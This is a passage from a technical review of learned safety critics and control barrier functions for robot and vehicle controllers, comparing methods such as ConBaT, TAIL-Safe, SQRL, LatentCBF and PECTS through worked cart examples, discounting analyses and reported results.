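They assume that the system's equations of motion are known and that an expert has supplied safe states together with the actions taken there. Instead of recorded failures, they surround the region covered by the demonstrations with a thin layer of points and label these unsafe. The critic h must then pass three tests:

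1. At every sampled point of the surrounding layer, h is at most −γ₁.
2. At the expert's states, except those close to the layer, h is at least γ₂.
3. At every expert state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition with γ₃ to spare: dh/dt + α(h) ≥ γ₃, where α(h) is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0.

The positive margins γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ ensure that the conditions tested at the samples also hold between them, provided that the critic cannot change too quickly. Suppose h is −0.3 at each sample in the layer and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Then h is negative within 0.06 of each sample, and if every point of the layer lies closer than this to a sample, h is negative on the whole layer. In general, the distance from any point to the nearest sample, multiplied by the steepest slope, must not exceed the margin. The same reasoning extends the second and third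 tests to the regions around the expert's states, except that the third needs a bound on how quickly the barrier condition changes, which requires a bound on how quickly h's gradient changes.

When all of these conditions hold, h is a valid barrier function on the covered region. The condition requires only one suitable action at each state, and the expert has demonstrated one. Applying the condition to recorded actions is therefore sound when they come from safe runs. This may be stricter than necessary, since a better action may exist, but it introduces no contradiction.

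Dropping the safe labels near the layer gives the score room to fall from γ₂ to −γ₁ without a steep slope. The unlabelled stretch in ConBaT's failed runs gives its score similar room. But ConBaT's decay loss has no counterpart to γ₃, so it reaches zero as soon as the condition is just met, which leaves no margin for states even slightly different from the recorded ones.

Robey and colleagues checked every condition for a system with two state variables. The expert's states left gaps of at most 0.0167 and the layer's samples left gaps of at most 0.0333, with γ₁ = 0.3, γ₂ = 0.1 and γ₃ = 0.01. The slope of h could therefore be at most 6 near the safe samples and had to be below 9 in the layer. The left side of the barrier condition could change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. The critic met these limits at all samples. It was a weighted sum of 200 cosine functions, whose slopes are easy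 to bound, rather than a deep network.

They also trained a small neural network to keep two simulated aircraft apart, a problem with six state variables. The aircraft avoided each other from every starting position tested, including when the critic was trained on demonstrations from people playing a video game. The evidence for safety here comes from these simulated flights rather than from a check of the conditions.

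### Why image-based systems fall short

The number of samples needed to cover a d-dimensional region of width r with gaps of ε grows roughly as (r/ε)^d. With a width of 1 and gaps of 1/60, that is 3,600 samples in two dimensions and about 47 billion in six. ConBaT's 64-number vectors would need around 10^114. This overstates the difficulty, because the vectors a car produces fill only a tiny part of the 64-dimensional space. In a fixed building, a single laser scan depends only on the car's position and heading. Robey and colleagues make a similar point about demonstrations, which concentrate on the states that matter for the task. The recordings must still cover the part of the space the car reaches densely enough, and Meng and colleagues do not try to show that they do. When they plotted their critic's scores over the office map, they found an unsafe area with positive scores, and they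 suggest that the critic may have interpolated badly there.

The slopes are also hard to bound. Computing the steepest slope of a deep network exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper limit, but it is usually far above the true slope and would require far more samples. Better methods exist for bounding the network's slope, but for the slope of its gradient, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method except sampling after training, which can miss the steepest place. Engineers can also design the critic so that its score has a bounded slope, as Ahmed and Begum do. This meets one condition, but dense samples and known dynamics are still needed.

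Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the theory to measurements such as camera images. Their method allows for errors by making the barrier condition stricter. It subtracts one amount that grows with the possible error in the model of motion, and another equal to the possible error in the estimated state times a bound on how fast the condition changes. The method is valid only if both error limits hold and the image contains enough information to determine the state, which it may not when one object hides another.

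Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. An 18-layer network estimated the car's sideways distance from its path using the dashboard image. The controller received the car's speed, its heading error and an internal variable of the speed controller directly, so the critic worked with four numbers and a simple model of the car's motion. This is much easier than scoring images without a known model of how they change. Even so, they set the limit on the image network's error at 0.1 and picked the slope bounds by hand instead of deriving them. They acknowledge that satisfying all the constraints "may in practice not be possible". In a separate test with perfect knowledge of the state, one run still ended in a collision, on a course that had supplied no training data.

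## Training a critic to predict the worst point ahead

ConBaT's decay loss limits how fast a score may fall, but it does not specify how low the score should be 30 steps before a crash. Other systems compute a target for each step. They start from a margin function, which scores only the current state, and train the critic to predict the lowest margin the system will reach from that state onward. This prediction is called a safety value. If a robot's margin is 3 now, 1 at the next step and 2 at the one after, the lowest margin ahead is 1 from the first two states and 2 from the last. The safety value can be negative long before the margin is, so nobody has to hand-label the states that lead to a crash.

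The lowest margin ahead obeys a simple recursion:

V(now) = min(margin now, V(next)).

A critic can therefore learn from single steps. Its target at each state combines the margin there with the score of the next state.

### Why these critics discount the future

The recursion has more than one solution. If all margins lie between −1 and 1, a critic that scores every state −5 satisfies it, because the minimum of any margin and −5 is −5. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, note that a numerical solver must start from one particular set of values to avoid such false solutions. They remove this problem by borrowing a discount factor γ from reinforcement learning, set slightly below 1 to reduce the influence of later steps. The equation then has one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from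 any starting values. They checked this on a system much like the cart, with accelerations of up to 2 and a position that had to stay between 0 and 4. Starting from zeros gave the same answer as starting from the margins, to within 0.0003.

Training converges more slowly the closer γ is to 1, because each full round of updates is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error to γ times its previous value. Cutting the error to a hundredth can take about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. A smaller γ speeds up training but gives distant failures less weight. How much this matters depends on where γ appears in the equation, and three versions of the equation are in use.

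### A discounted probability of failure

SQRL, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning to be Safe*, is an early system of this kind. It needs no graded margin, only an indicator of whether a state is a failure. Its critic scores a state and an action:

Q(now) = 1 if the present state is a failure, and otherwise γ · average Q(next).

A high score means danger here, whereas safety critics usually give high scores to safe actions. SQRL samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose score exceeds a limit, and picks among the rest, favouring the more probable ones. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the one with the lowest score.

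By default the limit is 0.1 and γ is 0.7, so the critic gives little weight to distant failures. SQRL rejects an action if it leads to certain failure in six steps, which scores 0.7⁶ = 0.118, but allows it if the failure is seven steps away, which scores 0.082. A 12% chance of failing at the next step would also score about 0.082, so the score alone is not enough to tell how likely a failure is or how soon it would come.

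Srinivasan and colleagues trained their policies in simulation by reinforcement learning, not imitation, first on an easy version of a task and then on a harder one. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic, a third as often as without it. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic but did the task less well. In a navigation task with a bridge between two lava pits, a limit of 0.05 made the agent take the long way round, and a limit of 0.2 let it cross the bridge.

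The paper also proves that the discounted failure probability stays below the limit, under assumptions that it does not impose in the experiments. These include that the critic is exact and that every state outside the failure set has an action that can lead to another state outside it. The cart violates the second assumption when it is 0.3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, because it will hit the wall by the next step whatever action it takes.

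### A discounted minimum

TAIL-Safe keeps the minimum and multiplies the next value by γ:

Q(now) = min(margin now, γ · Q(next)).

The discount factor is positive, so multiplying by it cannot change a margin's sign, and a negative margin anywhere ahead makes the present score negative too. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that, in continuous time, this kind of discounting does not change the set of reachable states and the recursion still has a single solution. They prove this for reaching a target, but state that the same arguments cover avoiding one.

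This version handles safe states poorly, and Akametalu and colleagues considered and rejected it. Discounting should make distant events matter less, and it does for negative margins. But multiplying a positive margin by γ moves it closer to zero, which makes it more likely to be the minimum. If a system runs forever without failing, its value is zero no matter how large its margins are. The sign is still right, but the score is the same for a robot far from danger and one at the edge of it.

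TAIL-Safe's tasks end after 80 to 120 steps, which limits how much discounting can shrink the targets. Ahmed and Begum use γ = 0.99, so if a success has a target of +1, a state 100 steps earlier has a target of at most 0.37. Elsewhere, the paper defines the target without a discount, as the lowest margin from the current step to the end. The margin is the combined score for visibility, recognizability and graspability. If it falls below zero in a run that later succeeds, all earlier states in that run also get negative targets.

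Such dips may have been common. If all the states counted as unsafe in the ablation tests came from the 118 failed runs, those runs would average 160 steps and the 152 successful runs would average 54, which fits poorly with the stated task lengths.

### The discounted reachability equation

Latent safety filters work on the compressed state of a world model. LatentCBF is one of them, and its critic uses the equation

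Q(now) = (1 − γ) · margin now + γ · min(margin now, best Q(next)),

where "best" means the highest score that any action can get in the next state. Nakamura and colleagues take the equation from earlier work by Fisac and colleagues. As γ approaches 1, the first term vanishes and the undiscounted recursion returns.

Here the discount pulls the score towards the present margin instead of towards zero. A system that can stay at a margin of 0.8 forever scores 0.8, so discounting does not shrink the scores of safe states. However, states that are safe now but cannot avoid failure score too high, because their present margin is larger than the worst margin ahead.

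### One doomed state, three scores

For a doomed state k steps from failure, all three scores can be computed backwards from the failure. In this example, the margin is +1 until the failure and −1 at it, and γ is 0.99. SQRL's score starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% with each step back, which gives 0.99^k. The discounted minimum starts at −1 and moves toward 0 at the same rate, which gives −0.99^k. The reachability score also starts at −1, but each step back multiplies the previous score by 0.99 and adds 0.01, which gives 1 − 2(0.99^k).

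| Steps to failure (k) | Failure probability (high = danger) | Discounted minimum | Reachability equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | −0.990 | −0.980 |
| 10 | 0.904 | −0.904 | −0.809 |
| 50 | 0.605 | −0.605 | −0.210 |
| 68 | 0.505 | −0.505 | −0.010 |
| 69 | 0.500 | −0.500 | +0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.366 | −0.366 | +0.268 |
| 200 | 0.134 | −0.134 | +0.732 |
| never | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Failure is certain in every row except the last. But the reachability equation gives a positive score from k = 69 onwards, so a filter that acts only on negative scores would not intervene there.

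The number k counts the steps left before failure when the system delays it as long as possible, which can be far more than if the system coasts. A cart at 20 m/s needs 101 metres to stop. At 100.9 metres from the wall it is doomed, but under full braking it takes 98 steps to hit the wall, so its score is +0.25. At this speed, the equation gives doomed carts a score of zero or more at all distances between about 90.4 and 101 metres.

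Raising γ moves the crossing point further back from failure. To keep every doomed state's score negative up to K steps before failure, γ must exceed 0.5^(1/K), which is 0.9931 for K = 100 and 0.9965 for K = 200. At γ = 0.995, the crossing point is 139 steps before failure, and the cart at 100.9 metres scores −0.22.

Raising the threshold also catches failures earlier. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.2 catches them up to 91 steps away instead of 68. Nakamura and colleagues use γ = 0.995, with thresholds of 0.2 in simulation and 0.05 for a switching filter on the real arm. They introduce the threshold to allow for learning errors, but it also offsets some of the discounting. With margins of ±1, the settings used on the arm would catch failures up to 148 steps away.

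A threshold high enough to catch every doomed state can make the filter very cautious. Akametalu and colleagues use a related formula that gives the same 1 − 2γ^k in this example. They prove that every state with a negative score is unsafe, and that a threshold of L(1 − γ^K) catches every unsafe state, where L is the largest margin and K is the longest time the system can take to reach its lowest margin. For L = 1, K = 100 and γ = 0.99, that threshold is 0.63, and a filter using it would intervene in every state with a present margin below 0.63, even if the state is safe. It therefore makes sense to raise γ as far as training allows before relying on the threshold.

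The crossing point also depends on the margins. If the margin is m before the failure and −c at it, the score k steps before the failure is m − (m + c)γ^k. With m = 1 and c = 0.1, a small violation, the score becomes positive at just k = 10. Engineers who smooth the margin function to give the critic a useful slope should therefore recheck γ.

The discounted minimum has no such crossing, but a network only approximates it. At 400 steps from failure the exact score is −0.018, and an error of 0.02 can make it positive. A higher threshold does not solve this, because a state 400 steps before a success scores at most +0.018.

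### Will this policy fail, or would every policy?

A recursion over time also needs an assumption about what the system does next. TAIL-Safe's critic uses policy evaluation, which assumes that the next action comes from the base policy, so the score predicts what will happen if that policy continues. LatentCBF's critic uses optimization, which assumes that the next action is the best one available. A negative score then means, discounting aside, that no policy could avoid the failure.

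Evaluation is a stricter test than optimization because, under the same recursion, no policy can score higher than the best one. When the cart coasts into the wall from 39.5 metres, evaluation with the discounted minimum gives negative scores to all 99 states before the crash, whereas optimization gives them only to the ten from which the crash is unavoidable. The range set by γ matters more for evaluation, because a policy may be heading for a failure that is still far off. With the reachability equation and γ = 0.99, evaluation would give the first 31 of the 99 states a positive score.

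A strict critic can leave a filter with no acceptable action. An evaluating critic scores one action followed by a return to the base policy. If the cart brakes for a single step and then coasts again, it hits the wall after 104 steps instead of 99. Every action at the start therefore has a negative score, although two seconds of braking would stop the cart well before the wall. Full braking still scores higher than coasting (−0.352 versus −0.370), so a filter that picks the highest-scoring action at every step would brake the cart to a standstill.

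Ahmed and Begum describe a non-negative score as a sign that some sequence of actions completes the task. This is a fair reading because the base policy supplies the sequence.

SQRL's critic also evaluates a policy, but choosing which policy to evaluate was difficult. The training data include reckless actions from early in training. A critic that evaluated the mixture of policies behind these data would rate even a cautious action as dangerous, because reckless ones often followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore define the score for the constrained policy, which excludes actions the critic rejects. In their implementation, however, the next action in the training target comes from the unconstrained policy, because the untrained critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected too many good ones.

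### Training the backup policy

An optimizing critic lets the base policy continue up to the last recoverable state. For a cart at 4 m/s, that is 4.2 metres from the wall, where only full braking from then on will prevent a collision. The base policy may not brake, so the filter needs a backup policy that does.

Training needs the backup policy as well, to find the best next score. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, could do without a separate network in a test with a simulated car. The car had a small set of possible actions, so they scored each one and took the highest. For the arm's seven action dimensions, even ten settings per dimension would make ten million combinations. LatentCBF instead trains a second network to output the action with the highest score. Training repeats four steps:

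1. Encode a randomly chosen recorded observation as the starting state. An arbitrary point in the compressed state space might not correspond to any real scene.
2. Run a policy from there inside the world model for eight steps, and store each state, action, margin and next state.
3. Move the critic's scores towards the right-hand side of the reachability equation, using a stored or newly computed next action in place of the unknown best one.
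4. Adjust the backup policy so that its actions get higher scores from the critic.

The imagined runs are short because the world model's predictions get worse over longer ones, so no single run includes both a state and a failure 100 steps later. Such a failure affects the scores of earlier states only because each update carries a score back one step and scores pass from one run to another through similar states, which also spreads any errors in the scores.

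The critic and the backup policy also depend on each other while both are changing. A weak backup policy makes the critic rate recoverable situations as less safe than they are, which leads to needless caution. It is more dangerous for the critic to rate an unfamiliar action as safer than it is, because step 4 then trains the backup policy to choose that action. The accuracy of the critic's scores for the base policy's own actions depends on which actions the training data contain.

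### Data, training cost and warning time

Evaluation from recorded outcomes is the simplest of these methods to train. TAIL-Safe computes its targets once, before training starts, and the network learns them by ordinary regression. TAIL-Safe needs no world model or backup policy. Training the critic took 45 minutes, and the whole process for a task, including the simulated runs, took about three hours. The drawback is that the critic applies to only one policy, so engineers who retrain the policy need new runs and a new critic.

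LatentCBF took more computation. Its world model trained for about 12 hours on 735 trajectories, and the critic and backup policy then trained for 120,000 iterations. But it needed labels only for visible failures, and the trajectories did not all have to come from the base policy. They also included random actions and human-controlled exploration. An accurate critic of this kind interferes least, because it leaves the base policy alone wherever a rescue is still possible.

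ConBaT's labels and decay loss require neither a margin function nor a backup policy, so they take less work to use when a suitable base network already exists. However, their success depends heavily on the weight of the decay loss.

Some direct evidence suggests that predicting ahead helps. Ahmed and Begum compared TAIL-Safe's critic with its margin alone on states that looked fine but came before a failure. The critic's average scores for these states and for safe ones were 0.93 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.29 for the margin. The amount of warning the critic gives is less clear. The paper reports an average of 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, in one place and 23 milliseconds, less than half a step, in another. Both are surprisingly short given that the critic's targets are negative from the first step of every failed run. Ahmed and Begum leave a comparison with latent safety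 filters to future work.

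## Scoring the state that an action leads to

A critic that scores only the present state gives every action available there the same score, so it cannot help a filter choose between them. The actions differ only in the states they lead to. For example, when the cart is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the corrected barrier function, h = d − v²/4 − v/20, is 0.8 whatever the controller does next.

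| Acceleration (m/s²) | Next distance (m) | Next speed (m/s) | Next h |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| +2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | −0.02 |

As before, only full braking meets the decay condition at a rate of 0.1. After full acceleration, no later action can keep the cart safe. The next distance is the same in every row because acceleration changes the speed one step before it changes the distance. A margin function that measures only distance would therefore rate all four actions equally, even when applied to the next state.

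### Predict the state, or predict the score

To score the next state, engineers can predict it with a world model and apply the critic to the prediction. Alternatively, they can train an action-conditioned critic, which takes the current state and an action and outputs the score directly.

He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, proposed scoring state-action pairs to save computation while the controller runs. In a later paper, *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), they use the same idea to dispense with a model of the system. They show that any valid barrier function h can be converted into an action-conditioned one. With positive scores for safe states, the formula is

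Q(now, action) = min(margin now, h(next) / (1 − α)).

Any action with a non-negative Q keeps the system in the safe set, and every state in that set has at least one such action. Testing only the sign of Q is less strict than the decay condition. In the cart example, coasting passes the sign test because it leads to h = 0.40, but it fails the decay condition.

The formula also caps the score at the current margin. If the margin is 0.3, an action that leads to a state scoring 0.5 and one that leads to a state scoring 0.9 both get 0.3. LatentCBF's critic has the same cap, because its reachability equation takes the same minimum. The cap does no harm when the filter only has to accept or reject an action, but it prevents the filter from ranking actions that lead to states scoring above the margin.

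### ConBaT's consistency loss

ConBaT's future critic, written C_f, has no such cap. Meng and colleagues train it to match the score that the present-state critic C gives to the next recorded state. For each recorded step, the consistency loss is

|C_f(s, a) − C(next s)|.

If C scores the next state 0.7 and C_f predicted 0.9, the loss is 0.2. The recordings contain only one action at each moment, so the loss never measures C_f's error on the other actions that a filter might consider.

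The absolute value matters when the outcome is uncertain, because a network that minimizes absolute error learns the median outcome, while one that minimizes squared error learns the average. Suppose the same state and action lead to a score of 0.8 in six recordings out of ten and −1 in the other four. The average is 0.08, but C_f would give the median, 0.8, despite a 40% chance of a crash. This matters little in a simulator where the next state is almost certain, but it could matter on a slippery floor.

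The paper is also unclear about whether the consistency loss includes the unlabelled steps before a crash. If it doesn't, C_f is never trained on an action that causes a crash, even though it is the only critic ConBaT uses to check actions. ConBaT's success on the racing track suggests that the team included those steps.

### How a gradient reaches the action

A filter that improves an action by following the slope of the score needs to know how the score changes with the action. With a world model, that slope is a product:

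change in score per unit of action = (change in score per unit of next state) × (change in next state per unit of action).

For the coasting cart, h falls by 2.05 for each extra m/s of speed, and each extra m/s² of acceleration adds 0.1 m/s to the speed. Multiplying −2.05 by 0.1 gives −0.205, so braking by 1 m/s² should raise the next score by about 0.2, as it does in the table.

In ConBaT, the action first becomes a token, a vector that encodes this action alone. The transformer then combines the token with the last 16 steps to produce an embedding. From there the designs differ:

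- **World model and one critic:** action → token → transformer → embedding → world model → predicted next state → C.
- **Future critic on the embedding:** action → token → transformer → embedding → C_f.
- **Future critic on the token:** action → token → C_f.

The gradient travels along the same path in reverse. If any part of the path does not depend on the action, the gradient vanishes, even if the predictions are accurate. A world model that always predicted that the cart would coast would misjudge its next speed by at most 0.2 m/s, a small error, but would give all four actions in the table the same score. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of risks and defences, cites a study that found that accurate one-step prediction does not necessarily come with good control. Engineers should therefore also check how much a model's predictions change when they vary the action.

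### What ConBaT's comparison found

Meng and colleagues compared four versions on the track used for training, with 128 runs each.

| Version | Collision rate (%) | Crashes | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 100 | 128 | 63 |
| Future critic, no world model in training | 4.69 | 6 | 130 |
| World model and one critic | 1.56 | 2 | 200 |
| Future critic on the action token | 3.91 | 5 | 78 |
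| Future critic on the action embedding | 0 | 0 | 130 |

The best version does not use its world model when it checks an action, but training without one led to six crashes, compared with none for the best version. Learning to predict the next state probably makes the transformer keep information about what an action does, which C_f can then use. If the runs are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so it is moderate evidence that training with a world model helps. The track results do not show that the future critic is safer than the world-model route, because their gap of two crashes to none would arise by chance about half the time.

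Results also varied between repeated tests of the same design. In a separate comparison, Meng and colleagues report a collision rate of 1.5% for the token version on this track, or two crashes instead of five.

They write that the future critic needs more computation than the world-model route, but their table lists 78 or 130 seconds for the future critic and 200 for the world-model route. The table is more plausible because the world-model route runs an extra network. The predicted state probably also has to pass through the transformer again, since C was trained on the transformer's output.

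On two tracks that the critic had not seen in training, the choice between token and embedding made a much larger difference.

| Track | Embedding: collisions (%) | Token: collisions (%) | Embedding: runtime (s) | Token: runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training track | 0 | 1.5 | 134 | 77 |
| Silverstone | 0 | 54.6 | 148 | 82 |
| Austin | 61.7 | 96.8 | 181 | 77 |

These gaps are far too large to be chance differences between runs, though another round of training might change them. Meng and colleagues attribute them to the context that the transformer adds to the embedding. The first training phase may also have helped, because the world model had already trained the embedding to carry information about the next state. A small critic head given the token instead has to learn the action's effects by itself.

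The embedding version takes longer to run on the harder tracks, probably because the filter corrects more actions there and each correction requires backpropagating through the transformer. The token version avoids that extra computation and stays at about 80 seconds. The paper gives no results on the unseen tracks for the world model with one critic, so it is unclear which of the two approaches generalizes better.

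### Thousands of candidates in ten milliseconds

LatentCBF scores many candidate actions and picks one instead of following a gradient, so the time each score takes matters more. Nakamura and colleagues timed both methods on the robot arm's 48 GB graphics card.

| Candidate actions | Predict, then score (ms) | Score directly (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.7 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 114.6 | 0.32 |
| 50 | out of memory | 1.85 |
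| 3,800 | out of memory | 3.96 |
| 7,600 | out of memory | 9.60 |

The world model has only 19 million parameters, but it represents each moment as 256 image patches with 786 numbers each, about 201,000 numbers in all, and has to predict a new set for every candidate action. Each prediction takes about 4 milliseconds, so 7,600 candidates would take roughly half a minute even with unlimited memory. The direct critic averages the patches into a single vector of 786 numbers and combines it with each action in a small network.

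The world-model route is more practical for a machine with a single control. Nakamura and colleagues tried only 27 actions per decision in their car simulation. Even at 4 milliseconds each, these would take about 0.1 seconds, or one time step of that simulation. A smaller world model would be faster.

The direct critic is faster to run but harder to train, because it needs accurate scores for many combinations of state and action, while a state critic needs only one score per state. LatentCBF's critic also learned from runs imagined by the world model, so the model's mistakes can still affect the scores even though the filter no longer runs the model.

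### How much prediction error the check can absorb

With a world model, the filter scores a predicted state, which may differ from the state the robot actually reaches. If the critic's score changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, a prediction error of e can shift the score by up to L·e. An action that passes the filter's check by less than L·e may therefore lead to a real state that would fail it.

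Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to systems with random disturbances. Their controller, PECTS, has no imitation policy. It plans its own actions with an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict an average next state and a spread around it. The spread is the square root of the summed variances of the state's components. An action passes if its slack,

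slack = h(predicted average) − (1 − α) · h(now) − L · predicted spread,

is zero or more. The paper then proves that in the real system

average h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now) + slack − L · (e₁ + e₂).

The result rests on these assumptions:

- The barrier function is bounded and changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- The real next state has a finite variance.
- The predicted average is never more than e₁ from the true average.
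- The true spread never exceeds the predicted spread by more than e₂.
- The prediction starts from the measured present state, and the executed action has passed the check.

If the slack is at least L(e₁ + e₂), the real system meets the barrier condition on average.

The experiments use L = 1 and a decay rate of 0.05. Suppose h is 0.40 now, so the next value must average at least 0.38. The model predicts a state with h = 0.39 and a spread of 0.001, which leaves a slack of 0.009. If e₁ is 0.005 and e₂ is 0.001, the real average is at least

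0.38 + 0.009 − 0.006 = 0.383,

and the action is acceptable. If e₁ is 0.010, the guaranteed value drops to 0.378, just short of the requirement. In a simulation where the robot moves up to 3 centimetres per step, this is the difference between a prediction error of half a centimetre and one of a full centimetre.

A shortfall of only 0.002 can take the system out of the safe set if it recurs at every step. In the worst case the bound allows, h falls until the recovery at each step offsets the shortfall, at −0.002/0.05 = −0.04.

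Kaypak and colleagues limit L through the design of the critic network, but they assume the error limits e₁ and e₂ instead of measuring them. L and the error matter equally because the bound multiplies them. If L were 20, the score could change by 20 per unit of distance, and an error of 0.005 would use up a slack of 0.1. ConBaT's critic has no such limit on its slope.

A similar calculation works for an action-conditioned critic. If C_f is always within e of the true score of the next state, the filter needs a slack of e, not multiplied by L. The model's errors also compound with the critic's, which is the reason He and colleagues give for leaving out the model. The consistency loss estimates e only as an average over recorded steps, while the guarantee requires the largest error over all the actions the filter might consider.

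Even when the condition holds at every step, random disturbances can still push the system out of the safe set. Kaypak and colleagues therefore also bound the probability of leaving it within K steps. In one plotted run of a simulated car, their new bound is close to zero for K = 25 (half a second) but rises near walls for K = 40 and K = 50. This is partly because the formula multiplies the current h by 0.95^K, which leaves 28% of it at K = 25 and 8% at K = 50. The bound is very cautious, as PECTS never broke a safety constraint in 6,000 evaluation runs across six tasks.

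### Measuring the error while the robot runs

Unlike a direct critic, a world model predicts a state that engineers can compare with what the robot observes a moment later. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this comparison to adjust the filter. After each step, the method measures the distance between the predicted compressed state and the one computed from the new camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest score, which the filter acts on. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter interferes less.

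They tested this on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. In the plotted runs, the car collided when using earlier latent filters, but the new filter steered it away in time. Ensemble disagreement stayed low across the zone and, as in TAIL-Safe's test, gave no useful warning.

The method can react only after an error has appeared. Its guarantee limits how often the error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles earlier calibration runs, because these set the largest radius allowed. That assumption may not hold if the floor has just become slippery.

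This comparison does not reveal every mistake. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same compressed representation. Any critic that uses this representation must then give both states the same score, so it will either accept the unsafe state or reject the safe one. Both routes have this problem, and better prediction does not fix it.

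### One step ahead or several

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a filter with a valid barrier function needs to look only one step ahead, because the function already accounts for the longer future. In the cart example, a filter that used only the distance to the wall would have to simulate 20 steps of full braking from 4 m/s to check whether the cart can stop. The barrier function replaces that simulation with a short formula.

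A learned critic may be wrong about the longer future, so looking further ahead could reveal dangers that it misses. But each prediction then becomes the input to the next, and errors build up. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the growth depends on how much one step of the model can enlarge a difference between two states. If this factor is below 1, the total error stays limited. At 1 it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and above 1 the bound grows exponentially. With an error of 0.005 per step, the limits are:

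| Steps ahead | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1.0 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| 25 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.492 |
| 40 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 2.213 |

LatentCBF limits its imagined training runs to 8 steps for this reason. PECTS looks 25 or 40 steps ahead and rejects a plan if any simulated copy of the robot violates the barrier condition along the way. It carries out only the first action of an accepted plan, then plans again from a fresh measurement, so the guarantee on the real system's next step needs only the first check. The later checks help it avoid plans that would soon leave the robot with no acceptable actions.

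Kaypak and colleagues also tested a planner that looked ahead in a similar way but used an ordinary classifier of safe and unsafe states in place of a barrier function. It was safe in every run of five tasks and in 89.5% of runs in the sixth. These results do not show that long lookahead can generally replace a barrier function, because the classifier did not have to learn to recognise states from which failure was already unavoidable. Two of the three simulated robots could stop at once, and the third's safety labels already included a buffer that grew with the square of its speed, as braking distance does.

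A safety check is more likely to need to look several steps ahead when the base policy commits to several actions at a time. LatentCBF's diffusion policy outputs 16 actions together, and checking the first does not show that the other 15 are safe if the robot carries them out without another check. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) therefore extends the barrier condition to the whole planned sequence. Checking each action just before the robot carries it out avoids the prediction error that accumulates over several steps, but it can reveal a bad plan only after the robot has started following it.

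## Giving the critic a slope that can guide a correction

A filter can correct an unsafe action by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action, which gives how much the score rises for a small change in each component of the action. This gradient can be useless for correction even when the critic separates safe from unsafe actions almost perfectly.

Ahmed and Begum found such a case when they compared TAIL-Safe's critic with a plain classifier of the same architecture, trained on per-step safe and unsafe labels. They tested both networks on 59,779 state-action pairs from the sweet-picking task. The classifier's AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen safe example scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, was 0.987. But its gradient had a length below 0.01 in 97.4% of the unsafe cases, and only 6.9% of the corrections that followed this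 gradient ended in a safe action. TAIL-Safe's critic had an AUROC of 0.999 and near-zero gradients in 1.1% of the unsafe cases, and all of its corrections ended in a safe action.

A critic can have a high AUROC and still have a flat gradient, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squeezing all the unsafe scores into the range from −1 to −0.99 without reordering them would leave the AUROC unchanged but remove almost all the slope among them.

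The correction rates are weaker evidence than the gradients because the corrected actions were scored for safety by TAIL-Safe's own critic, which the paper calls an oracle. TAIL-Safe follows that critic's gradient until the score is no longer negative, so its 100% rate shows that it always reached a non-negative score, not that the resulting actions would have worked. The classifier's corrections followed the classifier's gradient but were scored by TAIL-Safe's critic. The robot trials support TAIL-Safe as a whole, but this comparison used recorded data and did not test the classifier's corrections on the robot.

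### Where the slope goes

A classifier usually turns its raw output x into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.01, and about a millionth at p = 0.000001. The usual training loss keeps falling as confidence grows, even after the classification is right, so longer training tends to flatten the output further, which is called saturation. Most of the change in p happens in a narrow band around the boundary, so the slope available to a filter is almost zero on either side of the band and steep within it.

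Saturation also affects critics that predict the lowest margin ahead, if their margin function is a classifier. The table compares a margin that is +1 before the crash and −1 after it with a margin equal to the distance from the wall. In both cases the cart is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, and the critic predicts the lowest margin ahead exactly, without discounting.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Next score, yes-or-no margin | Next score, distance margin |
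|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| +2 | −1 | −0.02 |

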